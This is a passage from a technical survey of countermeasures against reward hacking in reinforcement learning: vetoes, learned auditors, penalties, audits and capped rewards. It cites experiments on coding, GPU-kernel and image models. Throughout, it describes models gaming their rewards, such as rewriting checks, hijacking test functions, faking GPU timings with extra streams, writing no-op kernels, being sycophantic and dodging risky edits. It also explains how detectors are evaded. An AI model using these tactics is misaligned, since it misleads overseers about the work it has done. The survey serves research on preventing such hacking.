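If an exploit is detected, the response loses any positive preference score but keeps a negative one. Avoiding the exploit earns no bonus. Ban and colleagues chose this one-sided form because a bonus for good conduct would give the model a new target to exploit.

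The results favour the veto over the bonus, which made passing the detectors a fourth reward component. Images from the model trained with the veto beat the original model's in 63.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.6 per cent for the model trained with the bonus. With a different preference model, the figures were 57.1 and 41.9 per cent.

The stated reason is less convincing, because training subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each image's reward. A bonus of 1 for every clean image therefore has the same effect as a deduction of 1 for every exploit, and vetoing one image raises the relative score of all the others. A more important difference may be that a bonus also rewards clean images that people dislike. The bonus can offset the low preference score of a dull image without text, whereas the veto removes reward only from images with a positive preference score.

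The veto's strength also depends on what zero means. Ban and colleagues normalise each component by subtracting the mean of the current batch, which contains 24 images for each of 48 prompts. Zero is therefore the average across many different prompts. These invented preference scores show the effect:

| Prompt | Honest image | Exploit before veto | Exploit after veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
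| Average | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hard | −1.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The veto puts the exploit below the honest image only on the easy prompt. On the average prompt, the exploit still scores higher than a below-average honest image, and on the hard prompt the veto changes nothing. The other two components may still lower the exploit's total, but the veto does not guarantee it. Giving a vetoed image the lowest preference score for its prompt would fix this, though every false alarm would then do more harm.

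The veto did not make the model better overall. The version without detectors won 64.2 per cent of comparisons and the veto model won 63.5 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. On a separate set of prompts, both won 56.3 per cent. But the two models had different strengths. Clean text accounted for 9 per cent of the veto model's wins and 3 per cent of the other's, and averaging the two models' parameters produced a model that won 66.0 per cent. All these comparisons come from single training runs.

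### A learned veto and its severity

Designers can write vetoes like these only for exploits they have already seen. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train a detector against an opponent. One language model, the hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. A small network, the auditor, learns to use the reward model's internal activations to distinguish the hacker's exploits from genuinely good responses.

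The auditor then stays fixed while a new policy trains on

R = r × Aᵞ

where r is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's confidence that the response is genuine, from 0 to 1, and γ is the gating severity. This is a graded veto. At γ = 0 the auditor has no effect, and as γ rises, any doubt costs more.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the auditor reduced sycophancy from 67.6 to 36.4 per cent, while helpfulness barely changed. Sycophancy in this test means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The auditor also cut cheating on coding tasks from 56.9 to 18.4 per cent, and the share of tasks solved rose slightly. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's outputs without an auditor left sycophancy at 43.1 per cent and cheating at 32.3 per cent, so the hacker's examples explain only part of the gain.

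In a test on high-scoring responses, the auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. The table shows the results of applying different severities to those two averages.

| Severity γ | Reward kept at confidence 0.89 | Reward kept at confidence 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 21% |
| 2 | 79% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | Under 0.1% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 reduces the reward for exploits more than the reward for honest responses. Beyond 2, exploits have almost no reward left, so most of the further reduction falls on honest responses. Beigi and colleagues got the best results with γ at 2 for sycophancy and excessive length and at 3 for coding. At those settings, honest responses kept 78 to 82 per cent of their reward and exploits kept 5 to 7 per cent.

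Gating does harm when confidence varies between honest responses, because it then cuts their rewards by different fractions and can change their order. Suppose one honest response has a score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, while a weaker one has a score of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.95. At γ = 1 the better response still has the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.67. At γ = 2 it has the lower reward, 0.58 to 0.63, so training favours the weaker response because it looks less suspicious. Even at the best settings, the correlation between honest responses' rankings before and after gating was only 0.58 to 0.75.

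Multiplication also works only if scores are never negative. If an exploit scores −2 and the auditor's confidence is 0.1, a severity of 2 raises its reward to −0.02. The one-sided veto for images avoids this error because it leaves negative scores unchanged.

### False alarms and missed exploits

A stricter detector catches more exploits but also vetoes more honest responses, and the balance between the two changes as exploits become more or less common during training. Suppose a detector catches 93 per cent of exploits and wrongly flags 6 per cent of honest responses, roughly the accuracy that Beigi and colleagues report. If 50 of 1,000 responses are exploits, it vetoes about 47 exploits and 57 honest responses. If 400 are exploits, it vetoes 372 exploits and 36 honest responses. A veto introduced before an exploit becomes common can therefore reject mostly honest responses.

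Ban and colleagues measured the effect of false alarms. Photorealism is a fault only when the prompt asks for something else, so they first checked whether each detector applied to the prompt. Without that check, the win rate fell from 63.5 to 55.9 per cent with one preference model and barely changed with the other.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of required criteria grows. If a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a flawless answer passes all ten criteria 60 per cent of the time and all thirty 21 per cent of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the judge was right on 95.0 per cent of individual criteria but on every criterion for only 87.3 per cent of responses, with about three criteria each. That system is slightly more forgiving than a strict veto, because an answer can still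 earn a reward if it only partly meets one essential criterion, but not if it only partly meets two.

As with penalties, missed exploits matter most on hard tasks, where honest work earns little. If an undetected exploit earns 1 and there are no false alarms, the detector must catch more than 70 per cent of exploits to make honest work the better choice when it earns 0.3 on average, and more than 95 per cent when it earns 0.05. A penalty can be increased to make up for a weak detector, but a veto can never take away more than the whole reward.

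The same judge gave undeserved credit in 18 per cent of cases when responses were written to fool it, and in 11.5 per cent when responses reasoned about the question but gave no final answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes how group-relative training can reinforce such errors. If a judge credits a vague answer for an action the answer never mentions, that answer can score as well as or better than one that includes the action, and the model learns to leave the action out.

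Training can also make a judge less reliable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared its evaluation judge with a second judge from the same model family as its training judge. On the untrained model's answers, 27.5 per cent of all the physicians' criteria were marked as met by the second judge but unmet by the evaluation judge. After training on the weighted sum, that share rose to 44 to 46 per cent, so much of what the model had learned was to satisfy one family of judges.

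A detector that works on one kind of exploit may also do little better than guessing on another. Beigi and colleagues measured how often an auditor ranks a genuine response above an exploit, where guessing would score 0.5. The auditor trained on coding scored 0.84 on coding exploits, while the one trained on sycophancy scored 0.58.

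## Experiments with penalties for detected cheating

Unlike a veto, a penalty can be any size. *Countdown-Code* tested small penalties on a number puzzle set up as a programming task. The model receives one file with a few numbers, a target and a blank for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. It must fill the blank with an arithmetic expression that uses every number once and equals the target, then return both files.

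The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The model can edit anything in either file, so it can also pass the check by changing the target to a number it can reach or rewriting the check to accept everything. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, and the researchers can compute this reward exactly for every attempt.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. These were all the solutions that had passed the check, including about 1.2 per cent that had passed by cheating. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, cheated on more than 96 per cent of puzzles by the end of reinforcement learning.

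Several remedies were tested on that model. The penalty reduced the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Inoculation prompting added an instruction during training that allowed the model to use the loophole, and removed the instruction afterwards, so that the model would cheat only when given it. All the remedies brought cheating below 20 per cent, but they had very different effects on real performance.

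| Remedy | True reward during training |
|---|---|
| Flat penalty | Recovered and kept rising |
| Mild instruction not to tamper | Settled near 0.40 |
| Strict instruction not to tamper | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Removing cheats from the preparatory data | Rose to about 0.78, the highest |

### How a small deduction can work

The penalty worked, which is surprising because detected cheating still earned a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. By the break-even rule for penalties, even with a perfect detector, cheating earns more on average than an honest attempt on any puzzle that the model honestly solves less than 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, respectively.

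The comparison within each group helps to explain the result. Suppose eight attempts at a puzzle include two correct answers, two cheats and four failures. With p = 0.5, each cheat earns 0.5 and the group's mean reward is 0.375, so the cheats are above average and training makes cheating more likely. With p = 0.75, each cheat earns 0.25 and the mean is 0.31, so the cheats are below average. If the group has six correct answers and two cheats, even the smallest penalty puts the cheats below average. The penalty becomes more effective as the model gets better at the puzzle, and larger penalties start to work sooner. In the experiment, larger penalties reduced cheating more.

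In a group with no correct answer, none of the three penalties has any effect. Answers that cheat still score higher than answers that fail, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.25. A penalty of this kind therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the problems.

The penalty also reduced cheating on ordinary programming tests. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the share of passing solutions that cheated was 0.38 after training without a penalty and 0.15 after training with the largest penalty. On harder LeetCode problems, the corresponding shares were 0.14 and 0.03. Even with the largest penalty, the HumanEval rate remained above the 0.03 measured before any of this training.

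The detector in these experiments misses no cheats and raises no false alarms, because the penalty formula compares the proxy reward with the true reward on every attempt. *Countdown-Code* argues that comparing the files before and after would work as well without the true reward, because every cheat changes something that the model should have left alone. That holds for this puzzle but not for programming in general. On HumanEval, the model mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into the solution itself, a file it is supposed to edit. The researchers needed a language model as judge to count those cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

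### Penalising or discarding

A designer who detects a cheat can exclude it from training instead of penalising it. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared penalising cheats with excluding them, using detectors of varying quality. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, had to solve medium and hard LeetCode problems. A solution earned a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a loophole let the model replace that function with its own.

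With no countermeasure, the model found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models used it in 79 per cent of their answers. The researchers then either deducted 3.0 from the reward of each flagged rollout or discarded the rollout. They trained three times with each combination of countermeasure and detector, changing the random seed, which sets the order of the training problems among other things.

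With exact labels, the penalty left hacking at about zero and discarding flagged rollouts left it at 0.9 per cent. To the researchers' surprise, models trained either way solved more problems than a model trained with no loophole. The researchers then flipped 10 or 30 per cent of the labels at random to simulate worse detectors, and also tried two real detectors. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right about 80 per cent of the time during penalty training and prevented hacking in all three runs. With discarding, hacking appeared in one of three runs. A language-model judge caught most hacks but was right only about half the time. Penalising the rollouts it flagged still gave some protection, but models learned to hack in two of the three runs that discarded them.

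Most runs either avoided hacking or ended with a hacking rate of 40 to 60 per cent. The rate exceeded 20 per cent in four of the runs that discarded rollouts and in one that used a penalty. That penalty run used the most accurate detector, at 90 per cent, so three runs are too few to rank the detectors.

Penalizing flagged solutions harmed coding ability more than discarding them did. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems, with a margin of error of about two points. When the detector wrongly flags an honest solution, discarding it removes only one training example, whereas penalizing it teaches the model to avoid whatever that solution did.

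In the one penalty run that failed, the penalty of 3.0 was slightly too small. A hack that the detector missed earned 3.5 and one that it caught earned 0.5. With nine in ten caught, hacking earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for a well-formatted failure. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average to −0.10. If the detector also flags one honest attempt in ten, then under the 3.0 penalty honest work earns an average of 0.2 plus 3.0 times its success rate. Hacking then earns more on any problem that the model solves less than 20 per cent of the time, and the model's average success rate before training was about 20 per cent.

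### What ten seeds showed

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop version of this work, added a medical environment in which the model earns partial reward for sycophancy. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Results were less encouraging in a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, in which Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each coding experiment with ten seeds and for twice as many steps.

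Discarding with exact labels, which had seemed almost perfect, now failed in four of the ten runs. The labels counted a rollout as a hack only if it replaced the test function and its solution was also wrong, so rollouts that replaced the function but had a correct solution stayed in the training data and earned full reward. This reinforced the replacement, and hacks followed. A penalty discourages the hack and some closely related behaviour, whereas discarding discourages neither, so its filter has to cover everything closely related to the hack.

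The follow-up also found that real detectors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy. The simulated detectors, whose labels were randomly flipped to give 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, prevented hacking at least as well as probes and judges that had scored as high or higher before training. Unlike random errors, a real detector's errors follow patterns, which some runs learned to exploit.

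The judges' scores before training also poorly predicted their accuracy during training. Four language models performed similarly as judges on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained against the strongest judge solved 19.4 per cent of problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained against the default judge. The probe that succeeded in the earlier benchmark had learned from examples of the same hack, which a designer would have only after the hack had appeared. But the main probe in the follow-up learned from unrelated examples of deception, and in most runs that used it as a penalty, the model still hacked.

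### Resetting a caught hack or reversing it

A reliable check often exists but takes too many resources to run on every rollout. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a limited number of these checks, which they call audits, and what reward to give a hack when an audit catches it. They used the LeetCode environment and the number puzzle, starting from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their rollouts.

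Let a be the reward for passing the cheap check and b the reward for failing it. An obvious choice is to give a caught hack b, the same as any other failure. Li and colleagues instead propose a reflected penalty, which sets the reward to

2b − a

This is as far below b as a is above it. Suppose a = 1, b = 0, and a group of eight attempts contains six failures and two passes, both hacks. The table shows the advantages that result from different rewards for the hacks.

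| Reward for each hack | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no audit) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.25 (*Countdown-Code*'s largest penalty) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 (reset to failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (reflected penalty) | −1.73 | +0.58 |

When the audits reset the hacks to 0, all eight rewards are equal, so the model learns neither to hack nor to avoid hacking from this group. Setting the hacks to −1 instead reverses every advantage, so the model learns that an honest failure is better than a hack. It can't learn more than that from a group with no correct answer.

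When training divides by the standard deviation, a penalty of −0.1 would work as well as −1 in this group. In one LeetCode run, a penalty a tenth the size of the reflected one also suppressed hacking. The exact value matters more without that division.

The reflected penalty reduced hacking far more than resetting did. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each LeetCode step, 46 per cent of rollouts were still hacking at the end with resetting, compared with 0.04 per cent with the reflected penalty. Even when every pass was audited, three runs with resetting ended with hacking at 21, 1 and 8 per cent, whereas the reflected penalty eliminated it.

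### Which rollouts to audit

Li and colleagues audit the groups with the fewest passes first. A single hack in a group with seven failures has an advantage of 2.65, while six hacks in a group with two failures have an advantage of only 0.58 each. The one check needed to audit the first group therefore reverses a much stronger push towards hacking than any of the six checks needed to audit the second.

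On LeetCode, with enough audits for a third of all passes, auditing in this order cut hacking to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order with the same penalty left hacking at 36 to 52 per cent, and auditing individual passes at random left it at 46 to 56 per cent. The ordered audits also used about half as many checks as either alternative. Much of that reduction came from the drop in hacking, because the number of audits was set as a fraction of the passes and there were fewer passes once the hacks had gone.

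On the number puzzle, ordered audits used 28 per cent as many checks as a full audit, and accuracy on new puzzles stayed within about two percentage points of the full audit's. Li and colleagues could also usually predict whether a scheme would work from the sign of the sum of the advantages it would leave on hacks at the start of training. This prediction was correct for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it beforehand.

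These savings depend on a strong check that makes no mistakes. In both environments that check was easy to run, and the researchers limited its use only for the experiment. Each run lasted 40 steps, too short to show whether hacking would return.

### The shape of a penalty

A designer also has to decide how fast a penalty should grow. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video clip, using any words. The accuracy score ignored synonyms, so repeating an emotion in different words didn't lower it, and every extra word was another chance to match the correct list. The model began to produce long lists.

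They tried three penalties that multiply the score by a fraction when the list is too long. If the correct list has m words and the model gives n, with n larger than m, the fractions are

- strict: 1 ÷ (n − m + 1)
- proportional: m ÷ n
- logarithmic: log m ÷ log n

For a correct list of three words, they shrink as follows.

| Words given | Strict | Proportional | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
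| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

All three penalties stopped the long lists and barely reduced accuracy. The model scored 68.4 without a penalty and between 67.6 and 68.1 with one, and repeated runs showed no clear difference between the logarithmic and proportional versions. Lian and colleagues recommend those two because the strict penalty caused what they call "reward degradation" during training.

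Suppose the correct list has three emotions and the model gives three words, two of them right, for a score of 0.67. Adding the missing emotion as a fourth word raises the score to 0.86 before any penalty. The penalty reduces that to 0.43 in its strict version, 0.64 in the proportional one and 0.68 in the logarithmic one. Only the logarithmic penalty leaves the model better off for adding a word that is certainly correct. But when the correct list has a single word, the logarithmic penalty gives any longer answer a score of zero, because log 1 is zero.

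Choosing a shape was fairly easy here because the detector only has to count words.

### Size, accuracy and training method together

The size of penalty a detector needs depends on its accuracy, as the probe in the LeetCode follow-up illustrates. Wong and colleagues tried three alarm thresholds and measured the probe's accuracy on a separate set of solutions. The last column shows the result of applying the break-even rule to the measured rates for a model that solves 20 per cent of its problems. Such a model earns 1.1 on average for honest work and 3.5 for an undetected hack.

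| Threshold | Hacks caught | Honest work flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13% | 0.8% | 19.7 |
| Medium | 51% | 9.6% | 5.8 |
| Low | 88% | 39.7% | 5.0 |

The usual penalty of 3.0 is too small at every threshold. Doubling it to 6.0 would be enough at the medium and low thresholds. In the experiments, light penalties and high thresholds did not reduce hacking. Hacking became less common as the penalty made up a larger share of the total reward.

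However, a larger penalty can also discourage honest work. At the low threshold, a penalty of 6.0 reduces the average reward for hacking to −1.8, but false alarms reduce the average for honest work to −1.3. The model would then do better with any answer that never raised an alarm, even a useless one. Wong and colleagues saw something similar when they made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, which deducts a little from almost every answer. At double weight, 40 per cent of those runs collapsed and produced only wrong answers. The average deduction at that weight was close to the reward for a correct solution, so the model was learning mainly from the probe.

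Group-relative training further limits what a larger penalty can do. When Li and colleagues audited only a tenth of the passes on LeetCode, the reflected penalty failed. A much heavier penalty cut hacking to 2 per cent for a while, but hacking returned to 10 per cent by the end of the run and reached 45 per cent when they continued training. On the number puzzle, they also audited passes at random and enlarged the penalty to compensate for missed hacks, lowering the reward for a caught hack from −0.8 to −5.9. With division by the standard deviation, hacking remained at 19 per cent. One extreme reward dominates the standard deviation and lowers the mean, so hacks that escape the audit look better than average. Without the division, the enlarged penalty suppressed hacking, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than those trained with ordered audits.

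Training on easier problems also reduces hacking. Even with no detector, 60 per cent of LeetCode runs learned to hack on an easier set of problems, compared with all runs on the standard set. Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with lower thresholds. Depending on the detector, they also used either a stronger judge or discarding instead of penalties. In medical conversations, the combination reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

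The same changes gave mixed results on a task of writing short biographies. The reward gave too much weight to detail, and the model learned to invent facts. A stronger judge stopped this, but the probe barely helped. Before training, the probe had flagged 68 per cent of invented material and 32 per cent of sound material, but it caught only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged during training. If its false alarms stayed at 32 per cent, it was flagging honest work about as often as cheating, and no penalty could have made it useful.

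## Reports from training runs on coding products and GPU code

Developers of working products learn of a loophole only when their own agent starts to use it, unlike researchers testing a penalty, who usually put the loophole there themselves.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor deploys a version of the agent, turns what users do next into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours. Composer found two exploits in the rules that turned user behaviour into rewards.

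### Two cases without a score

Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

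In a hypothetical reward scheme, success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task that the agent solves 10 per cent of the time, an honest attempt averages −0.8, so training makes honest attempts less likely. If attempts with broken calls are discarded, training does not make those calls less likely, and they gain some of the probability that honest attempts lose. If a broken call scores −1 instead, an honest attempt has a higher average reward on any task the agent has some chance of solving.

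Wong and colleagues had some success in their LeetCode experiments with discarding hacks that would otherwise have earned full reward, which lowered the value of hacking. Cursor instead discarded failures that would otherwise have earned a negative reward, which raised the value of failing.

The other exploit involved edits, which supplied part of the reward. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wanted some questions, since requests can be ambiguous, but the reward function never penalised asking too many. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the function that they do not specify. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. They noticed the fall because they monitored the rate separately from the reward, and they changed the reward function to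 stabilise it. They do not give the new formula.

Scoring each edit against the average edit is one mechanism that would have this effect. Suppose three equally common kinds of edit earn 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so training discourages the riskiest kind, which earns 0.1. Once that kind is gone, the average rises to 0.7 and the middle kind falls below it. A question has no score, so asking one remains a safe alternative to whichever edits are below average.

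In both incidents the agent moved from scored to unscored behaviour. Developers can guard against this by scoring every way an attempt can end, including errors, questions and refusals, but they also have to set the scores at the right levels. Sun and colleagues scored every ending for their software agent, and it settled on empty submissions, which were penalised less than not submitting.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with in a live product, because users who want something done will notice it, and each attempt serves as a bug report. But this argument has a limit, because Cursor's own rule removed the broken calls from the training data even though users may well have noticed them.

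The account is good evidence that such exploits occur in a product people use. It gives no frequency for either exploit and no comparison of training with and without a repair. In Cursor's A/B test, which gave different users different versions, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Those figures measure the whole training method, so they do not show what the repairs contributed.

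### A clock that the model could fool

Code for graphics processors (GPUs) seems to offer a reward that is hard to fake. A program either returns the right numbers or it does not, and a clock measures how long it takes. The programs, called kernels, carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. In a typical task the model receives a reference version written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster replacement. The usual reward is based on

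speed-up = reference time ÷ new time

This ratio has no upper limit, so one false measurement can outweigh many real improvements. Four projects have dealt with the problem in different ways. All used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 such tasks, for training, testing or both.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found that 82 of the 250 programs from their initial training exploited a flaw in the benchmark's timing. A GPU can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at once, but the benchmark timed only the main one. The model moved work onto extra streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. The programs appeared to achieve an 18-fold speed-up but were not actually faster. The researchers changed the timer to wait for every stream.

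The model also shrank the problem it was supposed to solve and reused stored results from earlier inputs. In another hack, it returned an object that delayed the computation until the correctness check, after timing had ended. GitHub users found that hack, which suggests that a developer's own list of hacks is incomplete.

Two further defences act on the reward. When the reward leaps, a second model looks for cheating, with the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks as examples. The researchers also limit the reward itself:

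r′ = (r − μ) ÷ σ, kept between −1.5 and 1.5

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward distribution. Li and colleagues justify the 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already significant, but the formula limits the reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. If speed-ups average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ceiling is a speed-up of 1.5, which matches their justification. If they average 3 with a standard deviation of 4, the ceiling is 9. The ceiling therefore rises as the model improves or as hacks widen the spread, making it a moving limit like the one that failed in Fu and colleagues' clipping experiment.

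Training then standardises the rewards again within each group of attempts, which can undo the limit. If all the other attempts are equal, a single false speed-up has the same advantage with or without the limit. The limit is more useful when honest attempts differ. If four attempts have a speed-up of 1, three have 2 and one has a false 18, the mean is 3.5 and training discourages the honest improvements. With a limit of 3, the mean is about 1.6 and training encourages them.

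A large speed-up can be genuine. One solution ran 64 times faster because the model replaced multiplication by a diagonal matrix with an equivalent, simpler scaling. The researchers therefore re-measure any speed-up greater than threefold on a second GPU and accept it if the two results differ by less than 10 per cent. This removes random timing errors but would not detect the extra streams, which would produce the same false timing on any GPU.

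The finished system had an average speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. Its comparison runs cover the stages of training and the choice of examples in the prompt, but none removes the limit, the checking model or the database.

### Zero for using PyTorch

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) gave a correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its speed-up, and an incorrect one zero. In early experiments, a small model often copied the PyTorch reference into its answer. The copy was correct and ran at the reference speed, so it scored 1.3. Some answers wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed, and others inherited the reference program's method. These tricks relied on PyTorch's neural-network operators or the keywords "try", "except" and "pass", so the researchers gave zero to answers containing any of them.

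They also switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B. They reasoned that when a model cannot write a correct kernel, only hacks earn a positive reward, so group-relative training strongly reinforces them.

The stronger model found a subtler shortcut on tasks that chain several operations, where the aim is to merge them into one kernel. It merged only the simple ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the convolution, the operation most worth optimising, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded with a stricter check that gives zero to any answer containing a standard PyTorch operator.

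Suppose the convolution takes 9 of the 10 milliseconds and the simple operations take 1. Halving the time for the simple operations gives a speed-up of 1.05 and a reward of 1.35. A complete rewrite that doubles the speed but works only one time in five earns an average reward of 0.46. The veto reduces the first reward to zero, so the complete rewrite scores higher. The veto also forbids some sensible engineering, because PyTorch's own convolution may be the fastest one available, and a ban on "try" penalises legitimate error handling.

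During training, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 56 to 82 per cent, and the mean speed-up rose from 0.53 to 1.10. The project has no run without the checks, so these gains cannot be credited to the checks. Among other changes to the reward, a bonus for code that compiled led to kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. Raising the reward for correctness from 0.3 to 1 made the model concentrate on correct kernels and explore speed less. A different model, trained with a length penalty, stopped writing out its reasoning after ten training steps.

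### Six ways to fake a kernel

The company Makora required every answer to contain a kernel that the program could reach, instead of banning PyTorch operators. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) list six kinds of hack they observed. Their first check traces the names in the code from where the program starts and gives a reward of zero if it never reaches a kernel. The last column of the table is based on how that check works.

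| Hack | What the answer does | Caught by tracing names? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the standard operator instead of a kernel | Yes |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No |
| Identity kernel | Uses the standard operator, then a kernel that copies the result | No |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zero or multiply by one | No |
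| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | No |

Four of the six hacks satisfy the requirement without doing useful work in a kernel. To catch those, the project uses GPT-5 as a second check. It compares the code against the list of known hacks and can also report an unknown kind. The project is fine-tuning GPT-5 itself, so the judge and the model being trained may share blind spots. Tehrani and colleagues give no error rates for the judge.

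Incorrect answers earn zero, and correct ones earn a reward with a smooth cap:

r = sigmoid(speed-up − 0.8)

The speed-up is measured against TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler. A kernel that matches the compiler's speed earns 0.55, one that is twice as fast earns 0.77, and one with a false 18-fold speed-up earns almost exactly 1. With the cap, the false speed-up therefore earns less than twice as much as matching the compiler, whereas it would earn 18 times as much if the reward were the raw ratio.

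The cap also affects honest work. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one that matches the compiler's speed adds 0.55 to the reward, while doubling that speed adds only another 0.22. The results fit these incentives. With one attempt per problem, the share of correct kernels rose from 43.7 to 77.0 per cent, but average speed relative to the compiler rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the small gain in speed partly to this reward setting and partly to the harder problems the trained model could now solve, which lowered the average. They report no run without the hack checks, so the effect of those checks is unknown.

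### Milestones in place of raw speed

Only one of the four projects tested a limited speed reward against raw speed-up. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, trained a large ByteDance model with a reward that has four levels:

- −1 if the kernel is incorrect
- 1 if it is correct
- 2 if it also takes over 5 per cent less time than PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode
- 3 if it also takes over 5 per cent less time than PyTorch's compiled version

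They object to raw speed-up because some kernels are much easier to accelerate than others, so a few outliers dominate the reward. Suppose one policy runs 20 times faster than the compiled version on one task in ten and at 0.9 times its speed on the rest, while another is 1.5 times faster on every task. The first policy has the higher average speed-up, 2.81 to 1.5. If every kernel beats eager mode, the second earns more on average under the milestones, 3 to 2.1.

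The comparison run used raw speed-up over the compiled version for correct kernels and −1 for incorrect ones.

| Result on KernelBench | Milestones | Raw speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Faster than eager mode | 98.4% | 90.4% |
| Faster than compiled version | 96.8% | 60.4% |
| Average speed-up over compiled version | 2.11 | 1.25 |

The 36-percentage-point gap in the third row is large for a test of 250 tasks, but the table doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs. That row also measures almost exactly what the top milestone rewards. The average speed-up rose too, and it is more independent evidence because the milestones give no extra reward for speed-ups far beyond 5 per cent.

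The experiment does not show that milestones reduce hacking, because Dai and colleagues did not count hacks under either reward. They also used separate protections against hacking, whose effect they did not test. The agent could not edit the test scripts or fall back on PyTorch's standard functions, and the timer waited for the GPU to finish. They compared milestones only with an unlimited reward, so an ordinary cap might have worked as well.

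### Just above and just below a step

Suppose eager mode takes 14 milliseconds and the compiled version takes 10. The steps are then at 13.3 and 9.5 milliseconds.

| Running time | Milestone reward | Raw speed-up reward |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 ms | 1 | 0.74 |
| 13.0 ms | 2 | 0.77 |
| 9.6 ms | 2 | 1.04 |
| 9.4 ms | 3 | 1.06 |
| 5.0 ms | 3 | 2.00 |

Cutting the time from 9.6 to 9.4 milliseconds earns a full point, while cutting it from 13.0 to 9.6 or from 9.4 to 5.0 earns nothing. The incentive is therefore strongest just short of a step, where a small timing error or a minor trick earns as much as a real improvement.

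Measurement noise blurs the threshold for the top step. If the measured time typically varies by 0.1 milliseconds, a kernel that really takes 9.6 milliseconds passes about 16 per cent of the time, one that takes 9.4 passes 84 per cent, and one that takes 9.3 passes 98 per cent. An agent whose kernel just passes still gains from a small safety margin, but beyond that it has no reason to make the kernel faster. Dai and colleagues average repeated measurements, which narrows the blurred region.

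An agent far below a step gets no credit for progress until some of its attempts cross the step. This was less of a problem here because, before this training, the model already beat eager mode on 44 per cent of the benchmark tasks and the compiled version on 27 per cent. A weaker model could learn little from the same steps, as with gates. The trained agent's average speed-up was 2.11, far above the top step. This may mean that techniques good enough to beat the compiler, such as merging operations, tend to beat it by a wide margin. On tasks where improvement comes in small increments, a flat reward above the last step could limit the agent's progress more.

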